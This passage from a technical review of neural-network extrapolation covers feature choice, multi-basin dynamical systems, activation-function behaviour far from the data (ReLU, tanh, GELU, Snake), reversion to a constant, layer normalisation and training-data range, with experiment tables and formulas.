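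Here the wrong coordinates could be detected from the in-domain error, which was about 3% with them and 1% with the right ones. This wasn't possible with neural networks, because their in-domain error was between 1.2% and 1.5% with every set of features. The networks also extrapolated badly with every set, including the right one.

The next two experiments show the same pattern. In the first, models learned the rate of change 0.5 − 0.1x₁ − x₁x₂, which follows mass-action kinetics, the rule that substances react at a rate proportional to the product of their concentrations. The models trained on concentrations between 0.4 and 1.2 and were tested on concentrations elsewhere between 0 and 2. The second experiment used NASA's catalogue of planets around other stars. By Kepler's third law, the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to a³/M, where a is its distance from the star and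 M is the star's mass, so the logarithm of the period is a linear function of log a and log M. The models trained on 1,881 planets within half the Earth–Sun distance of their star and were tested on 481 planets further out.

| Target | Features | Model | In-domain error | Extrapolation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine | x | Network | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Sine | sin x, cos x | Network | 0.3% | 0.3% |
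| x² | x | Network | 1.2% | 85.1% |
| x² | Logarithms | Network | 1.4% | 83.3% |
| x² | Logarithms | Least squares | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Reaction rate | x₁, x₂ | Network | 0.5% | 24.4% |
| Reaction rate | 1, x₁, x₁x₂ | Network | 1.4% | 16.9% |
| Reaction rate | 1, x₁, x₁x₂ | Least squares | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Orbital period | a, M | Network | 6.9% | 79.0% |
| Orbital period | log a, log M | Network | 4.4% | 60.9% |
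| Orbital period | log a, log M | Least squares | 4.2% | 3.8% |

Better features solved the network's extrapolation problem for only one target in the table, the sine. Periodic features map the test inputs into the range of the training inputs, whereas logarithms only shrink the distance between them. For x², log x runs from 0 to 0.69 in the training data and from 0.69 to 2.30 in the test data, so the network still has to extrapolate. A least-squares linear fit continues in a straight line by construction, but the network's output does not. On the planets, the network and the linear model had the same features and nearly the same in-domain error, so the gap between their out-of-domain errors (60.9% and 3.8%) comes from the type of model.

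The linear model also recovered Kepler's law, with exponents of 1.493 and −0.493 where theory gives 1.5 and −0.5. This test on real data is easier than it seems, because astronomers usually use the law to calculate a planet's distance from its period and the star's mass.

### Models that do not retrain

TabPFN and TimesFM are networks pretrained on many datasets. TabPFN predicts missing values in a table from the rows with known values, and TimesFM continues a series of numbers. Both can be used on new problems without any change to their weights, so Aguilar and colleagues could vary the features without changing the network.

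TabPFN's extrapolation error on the sine fell from 226.2% with x as the input to 0.1% with periodic features. Logarithms did not help it on x² (80.3% error without them, 85.4% with them), because its predictions stayed within the range of the training values. TimesFM's error on the sine was only 8.9% without added features and 1.0% with them. Its original training seems to have biased it toward periodic continuations. Given values of the Taylor polynomial, it still continued them as a sine, with an error of 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial.

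### Partly right features

A modeller rarely knows the right features exactly. To study the effect of slightly wrong features, Aguilar and colleagues used a target that combines the average of the sines of several variables with their product, and tested it on inputs shifted by 2π in every variable. With two variables, the root-mean-square extrapolation error was 0.008 with the exact features and 0.554 with none. Features with a frequency 10% too low, sin 0.9x and cos 0.9x, gave 0.258. At most test inputs, a network with these features gives the output it learned for an input roughly 0.7 away from the correct one, so the error grows smoothly as the frequency gets further from the correct value. Its in-domain error was 0.004, compared with 0.008 for the exact features, so the in-domain fit did not reveal the mistake.

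Supplying the exact periodic features for only some of the variables gave a higher extrapolation error than supplying none. With four variables, the error was 0.353 with no periodic features, 0.503 with features for one variable, 0.599 for two, 0.535 for three and 0.009 for all four. Always predicting the average would have given 0.246. Aguilar and colleagues attribute the increase to the product term, which couples the variables. Even with all the right features, extrapolation fails when there are too few training points to cover the input space.

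### Validation just outside the training domain

When two models agree on the training domain, examples from just outside it can help to choose between them. Aguilar and colleagues tested this by using least squares to fit a model with periodic features, polynomials of degree 7 and 9, and a straight line to 200 noisy values of the sine function between −π and 0. Cross-validation on the training data selected the periodic model in 81.3% of 300 trials and a polynomial in the rest. Selecting the model with the smallest error on 100 further examples between 0 and π gave the periodic model in every trial.

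The comparison favours the second method, since it used 100 labelled examples that cross-validation never saw. The validation region was also as wide as the training domain, which stretches the meaning of "just outside". With narrower regions the advantage shrank and then reversed:

| Width of the region, as a share of the training domain | Right choice, with 100 validation examples |
|---|---|
| 0.6% | 66.0% |
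| 2.5% | 78.0% |
| 5.1% | 90.0% |
| 20.4% | 98.7% |
| 40.7% | 100% |

The earlier formula explains this pattern if ε is replaced by the difference between the candidates in the validation region. If the candidates separate at a constant rate r past the edge, their root-mean-square difference over a region of width w is rw/√3. A wider region, more examples and less noise all make the choice easier by increasing a single ratio, which is this difference times the square root of the number of validation examples, divided by the noise. Across 144 combinations of width, sample size and noise, validation in this region beat cross-validation in all 71 where the ratio was at least 6, and in only 4 of the other 73.

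A modeller can hold back the outermost part of the data as the validation region. This tests whether a model's assumptions hold a short distance beyond the training data. It cannot show that they hold much further out, because models that pass the test may still make different predictions there.

### Dynamical systems with more than one resting state

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, prove a related result for dynamical systems, in which a fixed function maps the current state to its rate of change. The training data are recorded trajectories. Consider a ball that rolls with friction over a landscape with two valleys. From almost any starting position and speed, it comes to rest at the bottom of one of them. Each resting state is an attractor, and the starting states that lead to it form its basin of attraction. No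 trajectory crosses from one basin to another, so recordings from one basin contain no states from the other.

A model that can represent any smooth rule can represent infinitely many that reproduce the observed basin perfectly but are wrong by at least some fixed amount elsewhere. Göring and colleagues illustrated this with the Duffing system, which describes a ball of this kind. They trained three types of model 50 times each on four trajectories from one basin: a neural ODE (a network that outputs the rate of change), a piecewise-linear recurrent network, and a reservoir computer, which keeps a random recurrent network fixed and fits only its output weights. All three matched the training trajectories but failed in the other basin.

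Göring and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. More data from the same basin did not help, so a small sample does not explain the failure. The same architectures fitted both basins when the training data covered both, so they had enough capacity. The researchers then took recurrent networks that were already accurate in both basins and continued training them on one. The error in the other basin rose about twentyfold, while the error in the training basin hardly changed. Training therefore moved the networks away from a solution that worked in both basins. The researchers suggest that ordinary starting weights favour systems with a single attractor, and that solutions covering both basins lie in narrower minima of the loss.

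SINDy behaves differently because its list of terms restricts the possible rules. Göring and colleagues prove that with the right terms in the list, any single trajectory determines the rule everywhere, apart from certain special trajectories. On the Duffing system, SINDy recovered both basins from data in only one when the list included third-degree terms. Without those terms, its rule was at best locally correct.

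*Catch-22s of reservoir computing* (2022) reports a similar contrast for a pendulum that swings over three magnets and comes to rest above one of them. The models fit a weighted sum of chosen features. With the exact force terms as features, they predicted the final magnet correctly for 85.0% of starting points. Accuracy remained poor with radial basis functions, bump-shaped features that resemble the true forces fairly closely.

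A flexible model can still choose the right rule. Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025), in *Learning Beyond Experience*, trained reservoir computers on ten trajectories from one basin of the Duffing system. The models found the unseen attractor and assigned most starting points to the right basin. On the magnetic pendulum, a reservoir computer trained in one of the three basins predicted the right magnet 67% of the time, against 47% for guessing the nearest magnet. The models were not given the equations or any special features.

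The result depended on where the training trajectories started. With ten trajectories in each case, the Duffing models worked well when the starting positions and speeds ranged up to about 7 or more in each direction. When they ranged only up to 4, the models predicted a false attractor near x = 1.11 instead of the true one at 3.16. A likely reason is that the two basins wind around each other far from the attractors, so trajectories that start far out in one basin pass on both sides of parts of the other. Much of the unseen basin then lies between training trajectories, so predicting there is closer to interpolation.

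Norton and colleagues accept that a rule in one region does not determine the rule in another, so their models must rely on some built-in preference. They suggest that this preference comes from the fitting method, which favours small output weights and hence simpler rules, but they did not test the idea.

### Does supplying the features supply the answer?

The sine experiment is circular because one of the features is the target itself, sin x, and the model only has to copy it. The reaction-rate experiment is nearly circular because the features contain every term and the fit only has to find three coefficients. These results show, unsurprisingly, that the right features are sufficient for extrapolation.

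In other experiments, Aguilar and colleagues gave the models less information about the target. For the target sin x · cos 2x, they supplied the features sin x, cos x, sin 2x and cos 2x. No weighted sum of these features equals the target, and least squares had an extrapolation error of about 82%. A network had an error of 2.5%, so it had learned how to combine the features. The features supplied the target's periodicity, but the network had to learn the shape of each period from the data.

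Another experiment separates the period from the values more sharply. Three types of sequence model trained on four periods of a label sequence that repeats every P steps, then predicted the next two periods. Each label within a period was chosen at random from 256. When the position in the sequence was coded as a point on a circle with the right period, which gives no information about the labels themselves, the average error was at most 0.2%. With the standard sinusoidal coding, which uses other frequencies, the models fitted the training positions perfectly but were wrong on 98 to 99% of the later ones, about as often as random guessing.

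Some of the models had to learn the period, starting from four adjustable frequencies. They also fitted the training positions perfectly, but their average error on later positions ranged from 7% to nearly 100%, and runs with different seeds often gave different predictions. These models could represent the right continuation, but training didn't reliably find it, even with a perfect fit. This is stronger evidence for the role of ambiguous data than the sine experiment, because the period wasn't built into the features.

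The features a network uses can also be unrelated to what it predicts. Aguilar and colleagues trained an image network to recognise tumours in stained tissue from three hospitals and tested it on a fourth, which stained its samples differently. They measured accuracy as the chance that the network ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one. This was above 0.99 on new images from the training hospitals but only 0.75 at the fourth. Converting all images to a common stain colour raised it to 0.98 there, although the conversion adds no information about tumours. Standardising the colours of each image worked equally well, so modelling the physics of the dyes was not essential. Applying the same random colour change to every image lowered the figure to 0.63.

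In dynamical systems, even a general assumption about structure can be enough for a model to work outside its training domain. In *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn a family of systems differing in one control parameter, such as the strength of heating in the Lorenz equations, a simple model of convection. They trained the models only on settings where the system comes to rest and tested them on settings where it becomes chaotic. Models without constraints fitted the training settings well but failed at the transition to chaos. Other models had a penalty and a restricted set of weights that limited how many parts of the learned rule could change with the control parameter. These models fitted the training settings about equally well and continued to work far into the chaotic range.

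The constraint limits the control parameter to affecting a few parts of the rule, without specifying which parts or how. In a second experiment, on a model of an oscillating chemical reaction, Trede and colleagues let one learned number control where the system comes to rest and another control how it behaves near that point. These models predicted both the start and end of the oscillations outside the training settings. Ordinary models given two numbers without separate roles did not, so the gain came from dividing the roles rather than from the extra flexibility. Both remedies depend on the real system having the assumed structure, and Trede and colleagues note that in some systems a control parameter may affect many parts of the rule.

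## How activation function and architecture set predictions far from the data

On the exoplanet data, a linear model extrapolated well, but a neural network with the same features did not. Outside the training data, a linear model's predictions stay on the line it fitted. A neural network's predictions there depend on its weights and, far from the data, mostly on the shape of its activation function.

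### The last straight piece

In a network with one input x and one hidden layer of ReLU units, unit i computes max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ), and the network adds up the units' outputs with weights aᵢ. Each unit is zero on one side of its corner, at x = −bᵢ/wᵢ, and a straight line on the other. No unit switches on or off between neighbouring corners, so the network's output is a straight line there. A network with 64 units has at most 64 corners, and its output stays a straight line beyond the outermost corner on each side. To the right of the last corner, the slope is the sum of aᵢwᵢ over the units with positive wᵢ.

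Deeper networks with many inputs behave the same way. Far enough along any straight path from the origin, every unit in the first layer stays on or stays off, so the layer's outputs change linearly with distance. The same then happens in each later layer, up to the output. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020), in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It*, prove this for ReLU networks of any depth and width. They also prove that a network of tanh units, which level off at −1 and 1, approaches a constant in every direction. The slope or constant can differ between directions. Both proofs use only the activation function's behaviour at very large positive and negative values, so they extend to similar functions such as leaky ReLU and Swish.

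No ReLU or tanh network can therefore track a sine wave or a parabola indefinitely, whatever its training data. But these results don't limit how far out the last corner can be. It could be at x = 3 or x = 3,000, and a network with distant corners could still follow x² over any range that matters in practice.

### How soon the line begins

Xu and colleagues, in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, addressed this question for trained networks. Their Theorem 1 covers a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime. This is an idealised setting in which the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scale, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Training then gives the same result as kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Choose a direction v and move out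 to the point tv. For any further step h, the theorem says that

(f(tv + hv) − f(tv)) / h → β as t → ∞

where the slope β depends on the training data and on the direction. The gap between the two sides is at most of order 1/t, so the bound on it is ten times smaller at ten times the distance.

An infinitely wide network can have infinitely many corners, so there may be no last corner beyond which its output is straight. A rough explanation for how fast the output straightens is that the hidden weights barely move from their random starting values in this regime. If a unit's weight and offset are independent standard normal variables, the chance that its corner lies more than t from the origin is about 2/(πt), which is 6% at t = 10 and 0.6% at t = 100. Fewer units can therefore bend the output as the distance from the origin grows.

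The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap at a given distance, and real networks have finite width and often more layers. Xu and colleagues therefore trained ordinary ReLU networks on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value targets with one, two or eight inputs. They varied the depth (two or four layers), the width (64, 128 or 512 units), the learning rate (four values from 0.001 to 0.05), the batch size and the starting weights. For each of more than 2,000 combinations, they followed the predictions along 5,000 random directions, starting at the edge of the training domain and continuing outward for ten times its range, and fitted a straight line to the predictions along each direction.

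They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the predictions that a straight line explains. The main text reports an R² above 0.99 in every case, while the appendix gives the more careful figure of over 96% of cases. This threshold is less strict than it sounds, because a straight line fitted to x² itself between x = 1 and x = 11 has an R² of 0.96, and one fitted to the square root has 0.98. The predictions were straighter than the targets, but an R² of 0.99 still leaves room for some bending just past the edge of the training domain.

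The extrapolation errors were consistent with the networks continuing in straight lines outside the training data. The networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root targets, but succeeded on linear targets over a wide range of settings, provided that the training data covered every direction from the origin.

### One parabola, three activation functions

In Rocha and colleagues' x² experiment, the ReLU network continued roughly along the tangent, while the sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

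These plateaus are well above 9, the target's value at both edges, because the output is still rising steeply at the edge and the units saturate one after another. Once all the units have saturated, each contributes either nothing or its full output weight, and the sum of these contributions sets the plateau's height. Different units are on at the two ends, so the two heights can differ. The prediction is bounded, but the error keeps growing because the parabola keeps rising. Rocha and colleagues incorrectly describe the error as bounded. At x = 10 the tangent is off by 49, and a plateau at 20 or 23 is off by about 80.

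GELU, the third activation function, is x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A single GELU unit with a positive input weight is nearly zero far to the left and nearly a straight line far to the right, but the output of this GELU network grew on both sides.

The reason is that a network contains units facing both ways. Adding a unit to its mirror image gives

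x·Φ(x) − x·Φ(−x) = x·(2Φ(x) − 1)

which approaches |x| and is already 2.99 at x = 3. In the trained network, 34 of the 64 units had positive input weights and governed the right-hand side, while the other 30 governed the left. Their contributions added up to slopes of 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 and x = −200 the network returned about 1,100 and 1,180, where the target is 40,000. A symmetric target such as x² generally needs units of both kinds. In the one GELU network out of 15 that levelled off on one side, every input weight had ended up positive.

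But between −6 and 6, the GELU network followed x² more closely than the other two. So the activation function's behaviour at infinity isn't enough to predict which network will have the smaller error at moderate distances.

Ziyin and colleagues ran a similar comparison on four targets, x, tanh x, sin x and x², using networks with one hidden layer of 512 units and 21 runs for each case. Outside the training range, the ReLU networks' outputs kept growing and the tanh networks' outputs levelled off, so each type did well only on targets that behaved similarly there.

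Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated well when their activation function resembled the target function. Tanh networks extrapolated a tanh target, but only if the training range was wide enough to include the region where tanh flattens. Networks with a cosine activation were so hard to train that the researchers used at most two inputs and excluded networks whose average training error was 100% or more.

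On their quadratic targets, two-layer networks with the activation function x² extrapolated well from the range −1 to 1 out to 5, but four-layer networks did not. A two-layer network with this activation computes a polynomial of degree 2, while a four-layer one can reach degree 8 because each hidden layer squares the output of the one before. By the Chebyshev formula given earlier, an error inside the training interval can grow by a factor of up to 49 at x = 5 for degree 2 and up to 46 million for degree 8, so a small error left after training that is harmless in the two-layer network can ruin the four-layer network's extrapolation.

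### What the |x| control requires

Rocha and colleagues explain why their positive control, |x|, works by naming two conditions for success. The target must be representable, meaning that some setting of the weights reproduces it everywhere, and observable, meaning that the training data are enough to identify that setting. For piecewise-linear targets, they take observability to require that every corner of the target lie inside the training domain. In their example of a failure, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth exactly, but training data that cover only three teeth contain no information about the other 47.

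Even for |x|, the training data don't determine the network's predictions outside their range, because an extra corner just beyond the data would leave every training prediction unchanged. The network extrapolates correctly only if training leaves no such corner, and the two conditions don't guarantee this. A ReLU unit that is off at every training input receives no updates from the loss, because small changes to its weights don't alter any training prediction. If it switches on outside the training range, its contribution there comes from its random starting weights.

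Xu and colleagues trained one ReLU network on |x| that extrapolated correctly and another, with different training settings, that failed. The same happened with |x₁| + |x₂|. They report that error depends more on these settings for such targets than for straight-line targets. Success therefore requires that training find the right weights, in addition to representability and observability.

### Drift towards the best constant

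In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that the predictions of image and text networks tend to approach a particular constant as the inputs become less like the training data. This constant, which they call the optimal constant solution, is the prediction that minimises the average training loss if the network has to give the same answer for every input. For squared loss, it is the average of the training answers. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the share of each category in the training data.

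The study covered eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, with shifts such as added noise, blur, drawings in place of photographs, and skin images from a different country. The networks were convolutional networks, the standard type for images, and a transformer for text. They trained with one of three losses:

- cross-entropy, for sorting inputs into categories;
- squared error, for predicting the reward of each possible answer, including declining to answer;
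- the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, for predicting a number together with its uncertainty.

Kang and colleagues measured how unusual a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. Their score was the classifier's average confidence, which runs from 0.5, when the two sets look the same, to 1. As the score rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the optimal constant, and the trend was much the same for all three losses. The networks that predicted their own uncertainty gave larger uncertainty values as the shift grew, so a general shrinking of the outputs would not explain the trend.

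The evidence from the product reviews is weaker because the researchers strengthened the shift by keeping only the test reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could bring the average prediction closer to the constant.

#### Shrinking features and dominant biases

Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming values, called features, by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. In a trained network, the weight matrices respond strongly only to the few patterns of features that are common in the training data. Kang and colleagues measured this on rotated handwritten digits and on small photographs with added noise. The larger the change, the less the features matched the patterns that the next layer responds to. Their product with the weights therefore shrank, and the effect built up from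 layer to layer.

Once the signal from the input has faded, the biases determine most of the output. Setting the features at a late layer to zero, which left only the biases, produced an output close to the optimal constant. An ImageNet network tested on sketches and artistic renditions showed the same trends.

For ReLU networks on two-category problems, one theory shows that training pushes sufficiently deep and wide networks towards weight matrices that each respond to essentially one pattern. If an input's features don't match that pattern at any one layer, the network's output is very small. The claim that new inputs don't match the pattern is a hypothesis, though measurements support it.

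#### Where the drift fails

Two exceptions help test this mechanism. Kang and colleagues made adversarial digits, which are images altered to mislead the classifier. These were further from the training data than ordinary digits, but the predictions moved away from the constant. The second exception was speckled "impulse" noise, added to photographs of faces from which a network estimates age. Blurring the photographs moved the predictions closer to the constant, but the noise moved them further away. The predicted ages rose as the noise increased, so the researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

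In both exceptions, the features grew instead of shrinking. Feature size therefore predicts the direction of the drift better than the input's unfamiliarity does. This supports the proposed mechanism, but only as a correlation, because the researchers did not vary feature size while keeping the image the same.

### Growth or reversion

The same network can grow along a straight line for some inputs and revert to a constant for others. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by ten multiplies the output by ten, so the output cannot shrink as an input moves straight out from the origin. The theory of Kang and colleagues concerns such networks but covers only inputs of length at most 1. Most of the shifts in their experiments similarly change the pattern in an image while leaving its pixel values in the usual range. Xu's theorem applies when the pattern stays the same and the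 input gets larger.

A single input variable allows hardly any new patterns, because every number outside the interval from −3 to 3 is a scaled-up version of one inside it. An image with thousands of pixels can differ from the training data in many directions to which the weights barely respond. Predictions are therefore most likely to diverge when a few unbounded variables go beyond their training range, and to revert when many bounded variables form an unfamiliar combination.

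Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference partly to two features of the architecture. A classifier's final step turns its outputs into probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and many large networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them. Neither feature is necessary for reversion. It also appeared in networks trained with squared error, where nothing restricts the outputs to probabilities. Kang and colleagues retrained their digit and photograph networks without normalisation and with two kinds of it, keeping everything else fixed, and found similar trends.

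*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) showed in a controlled test that layer normalisation can nevertheless stop this growth. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Far from the data, the values reaching it grow roughly in proportion to the distance, so the division cancels the distance and later layers receive values of normal size.

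In one experiment, ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units were trained on a sine, a straight line and a parabola, using five seeds. Without layer norm, the output continued in a straight line beyond the training data on every target. With one layer norm, the output soon levelled off, and the layer norm's position in the network made little difference.

Ziomek and colleagues' theory covers the average prediction of infinitely wide, fully connected networks over random starting weights. Without layer norm, some training sets make this average grow without limit. With at least one layer-norm layer, it stays bounded for every finite training set, although the bound rises with the number of examples and may be very loose. The result depends on how the network trains, and they also prove that, for some networks with layer norm, the parameter settings that minimise the training loss include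 ones with arbitrarily large outputs.

In a test on real data, models predicted a measure of structural similarity from nine properties of each protein. They were trained on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms and tested on larger ones. Here R² compares the predictions with the true values, and the figures are averages over ten random seeds.

| Network | In-domain R² | R² on larger proteins |
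|---|---|---|
| No layer norm | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Layer norm before the first hidden layer | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Layer norm before the second hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Layer norm before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The in-domain scores are nearly equal, so the comparison comes close to isolating layer norm as a cause of the difference in extrapolation error. The networks without it also made more extreme predictions, as one would expect if unlimited growth were the problem. But bounded predictions were wrong on the straight-line target, where the networks with layer norm levelled off and the one without it correctly continued the trend. Levelling off suited the protein data better than continued growth did.

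Ziomek and colleagues offer another reason why high-dimensional networks may not diverge. Their proof of unlimited growth uses training inputs that all point in roughly similar directions from the origin, but in high dimensions most pairs of random inputs are nearly perpendicular. None of these studies raised the number of input variables from a few to thousands while holding everything else fixed, so dimension remains a plausible cause that experiments have not isolated.

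### Changing the continuation on purpose

If the activation function causes a network to continue a sine wave as a straight line or a constant, a periodic activation function should correct this. The sine itself is an obvious choice, but shifting the input of a sine unit by 2π leaves its output unchanged. According to Ziyin and colleagues, this creates endless local minima in which training gets stuck. They propose a function that they call Snake:

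x + sin²(ax)/a

The Snake activation function, x + sin²(ax)/a, never decreases, which makes training easier, and has a periodic part whose frequency depends on a. Adding two Snake units with opposite input weights cancels their linear parts and leaves the periodic function (1 − cos 2ax)/a. Ziyin and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide Snake network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous periodic function with a piecewise continuous derivative to any accuracy over the whole real line.

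The "universal extrapolation theorem" guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The slopes also have to cancel exactly, because any leftover slope eventually makes the prediction drift away, oscillating around a sloped straight line.

In a test on sin x, networks with ReLU, tanh and Snake activations all fitted the training points, but only the Snake network continued the wave beyond them, with the right frequency and a slightly wrong amplitude. Because the target was the same for all three, this is better evidence about the activation function than a comparison between x² and |x|. The Snake network was not given the exact period, unlike the periodic features of Aguilar and colleagues, although the choice of Snake's parameter a still gives a hint. Snake's developers set a to 10 in this test and recommend values from 5 to 50 when they expect a periodic target,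 instead of the default 0.5.

A second test, on weekly temperatures on the Japanese island of Minamitorishima, is harder to interpret because the ReLU and tanh networks did not fit the training data properly. Their poor forecasts may reflect that failure rather than how they extrapolate.

#### Mixing networks of different depth

Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, kept the sigmoid activation and changed the architecture. They argue that ordinary networks extrapolate badly because such networks combine many building blocks of the same kind. To vary the blocks, they summed several sigmoid subnetworks of different depths. The table gives the mean squared extrapolation errors, averaged over test ranges of different widths.

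| Target | Ordinary network | Subnetworks of different depths |
|---|---|---|
| Sine | 1.172 | 0.082 |
| More complex periodic function | 1.592 | 0.416 |
| Quadratic | 0.218 | 0.149 |
| tanh | 0.0018 | 0.0076 |

The error on the sine fell by a factor of 14, and the error on tanh rose by a factor of four. An ordinary sigmoid network already matches the flat ends of tanh, so there was little room for improvement there. The ordinary network's error on the sine was very large. For comparison, always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of 0.5 over a full period.

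The new architecture cannot continue a sine indefinitely. Dakhmouche and Gorji themselves prove that any sigmoid or tanh network approaches a constant exponentially fast, and a sum of such networks does the same. The speed depends on the weights, so a network can follow a target for some distance before levelling off, as the sigmoid network trained on x² did when it rose from 9 to over 20. Mixing depths may delay the levelling.

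Their results on electricity data fit this interpretation. On average over three runs, the new network reduced the error by 23% on the shortest test range, 22% and 13% on the next two, and only 1% on the longest.

The experiment does not isolate variety among the building blocks as the cause. It gives no in-domain errors to compare with the extrapolation errors, and adding subnetworks can also change the number of parameters and how easy the network is to train. The supporting theorem doesn't establish this cause either, because its proof assumes that all the building blocks satisfy a single linear differential equation with constant coefficients, which sigmoid units with adjustable weights do not.

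#### Building a nonlinear step into the architecture

Xu and colleagues tested a more specific change with graph neural networks, which take in a graph of nodes and connections and pass information between neighbouring nodes. The task was to find the largest number of connections at any node. The training graphs had 20 to 30 nodes, and the test graphs had 50 to 100.

To find the largest number of connections any node in a graph has, a program can count each node's connections and take the maximum. If the network's architecture combines the nodes by taking a maximum, its trainable parts only have to learn linear functions, which ReLU networks can extrapolate correctly. If the architecture sums over the nodes instead, the trainable part at the end has to imitate the maximum, which it can do only within the training range. The network that took the maximum extrapolated to larger graphs when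 the training graphs were varied enough, while the network that used the sum did not. This method required the designers to know which nonlinear step the task needed.

Symmetry can help in a similar way. If an architecture guarantees that rotating the input rotates the output, a correct prediction remains correct after any rotation, even one absent from the training data. Rocha and colleagues point out that this guarantee covers only the directions in which the symmetry acts. If the input grows larger rather than rotating, the network extrapolates as it would without the guarantee.

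### Does representation explain the failures?

Rocha and colleagues conclude that their experiments isolate a network's inability to represent the target as the cause of extrapolation error, because ReLU networks succeed on the targets they can represent and fail on the others.

The first half of this claim holds at unlimited distances, but at moderate distances, whether a network can represent the function does not determine how large its error is. None of the three networks trained on x² can represent it, yet the GELU network stayed closer to it between −6 and 6 than the other two did.

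The second half is too strong, because networks also fail on targets that they can represent. The ReLU networks could represent |x| but missed it, and the sequence models of Aguilar and colleagues could represent the right period but did not learn it. The four-layer networks with a quadratic activation are probably a third case. If their units have biases, as is usual, an extra layer can pass a value h on unchanged by computing ((h + 1)² − (h − 1)²)/4, so a deep network can reproduce a quadratic exactly, but training did not find that solution.

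Experiments that keep the target the same but change the network so that it can represent the target give better evidence that representation matters. Using Snake did this for the sine, and building in a maximum did it for the graphs. Both changes restored accuracy outside the training domain. They may also have made the right solution easier for training to find, so the experiments show that the activation function and architecture matter but don't fully separate what a network can represent from what it tends to learn.

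## The number, range and placement of training points

In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, the graph network with a built-in maximum extrapolated to larger graphs only when its training graphs were varied enough. Every training set contained 5,000 graphs, so the right architecture and plenty of examples were not sufficient without that variety.

"More data" can refer to several different changes to a training set:

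- more points in the same region
- a wider region
- more directions from the origin, such as negative as well as positive values
- more points near the edge of the region

Adding training points tends to widen their range too, since a laboratory that doubles its number of measurements will usually also record a few more extreme values. But the two changes have very different effects on extrapolation error, which is easiest to see when fitting a straight line.

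### A straight line

Suppose the target is a straight line, and someone fits a line by least squares to n points whose noise has standard deviation σ. Measure x from the average training input, and let s² be the variance of the training inputs. The fitted height at x = 0 has variance σ²/n, and the fitted slope has variance σ²/(ns²). The errors in the height and the slope are uncorrelated, so the variance of the prediction at x is

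(σ²/n)(1 + x²/s²)

An error in the height shifts the whole line by the same amount, while an error in the slope shifts it more the further out the point is, which is why x² appears.

For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, s² is 1/3, and the factor in brackets is 76 at x = 5. The table shows how this factor changes with the training set.

| Training inputs | Variance at x = 5, as a multiple of σ²/n |
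|---|---|
| n points spread between −1 and 1 | 76 |
| 2n points spread between −1 and 1 | 38 |
| n points spread between −2 and 2 | 20 |
| n points spread between −1 and 3 | 13 |
| n points, half at −1 and half at 1 | 26 |
| n points spread between −0.5 and 0.5 | 301 |

Doubling the range reduces the error almost as much as quadrupling the number of points, because the variance depends on the square of the range. With σ = 0.1 and n = 100, the typical error at x = 5 is 0.087. It falls to 0.062 with twice as many points and to 0.044 with twice the range.

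The average in-domain variance does not depend on the range of the training inputs. It is always 2σ²/n, because x²/s² averages 1 over those inputs. Two training sets can therefore produce fits with the same average in-domain error, even though the variance at x = 5 differs almost fourfold between them.

Range matters even more for flexible models. For a parabola fitted to many evenly spread points, the factor at x = 5 is about 6,900. Doubling the number of points halves the factor, while doubling the range reduces it to about 410. This is the polynomial amplification described earlier, applied to noise.

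### What more points cannot correct

The formula assumes that the target is a straight line. If the target is x², the line fitted between −1 and 1 approaches the constant 1/3 as the number of points grows. Its error at x = 5 is then 24.7, much larger than the error from noise, and more points would not reduce it. Doubling the range to between −2 and 2 lowers the error only to 23.7.

Aguilar and colleagues observed both kinds of error in networks. They trained on 4,096 examples of a periodic target with four, six or eight variables and varied the noise's standard deviation from 0 to 30. With the exact periodic features, the extrapolation error grew roughly in proportion to the noise, as it does when a straight line is fitted to data from a linear function. With raw inputs, reducing the noise stopped helping below a level they estimate at 0.7 to 1.6, because the remaining error came from continuing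 the function wrongly. Compared with raw inputs, the exact periodic features reduced the error about fortyfold at low noise but only by about 30% at high noise.

### More points for a network of fixed width

A neural network can fit curves that a straight line cannot, but adding points inside the training domain soon reaches a similar limit. In the twelve-unit ReLU experiment described earlier, Rocha and colleagues reduced the error on x² between −3 and 3 from 0.399 to 0.052 by using 150 points instead of 5. The error fell mainly because the network placed its corners better.

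By their formula, better placement cannot reduce the largest error of thirteen straight pieces on this interval below about 0.027. If 0.052 is also a largest error, the network with 150 points was within a factor of two of this limit, and an error below the limit would require more units. In a separate test at eight widths with three seeds each, Rocha and colleagues found errors between 1.3 and 14.9 times the corresponding limit, so training often places the corners poorly.

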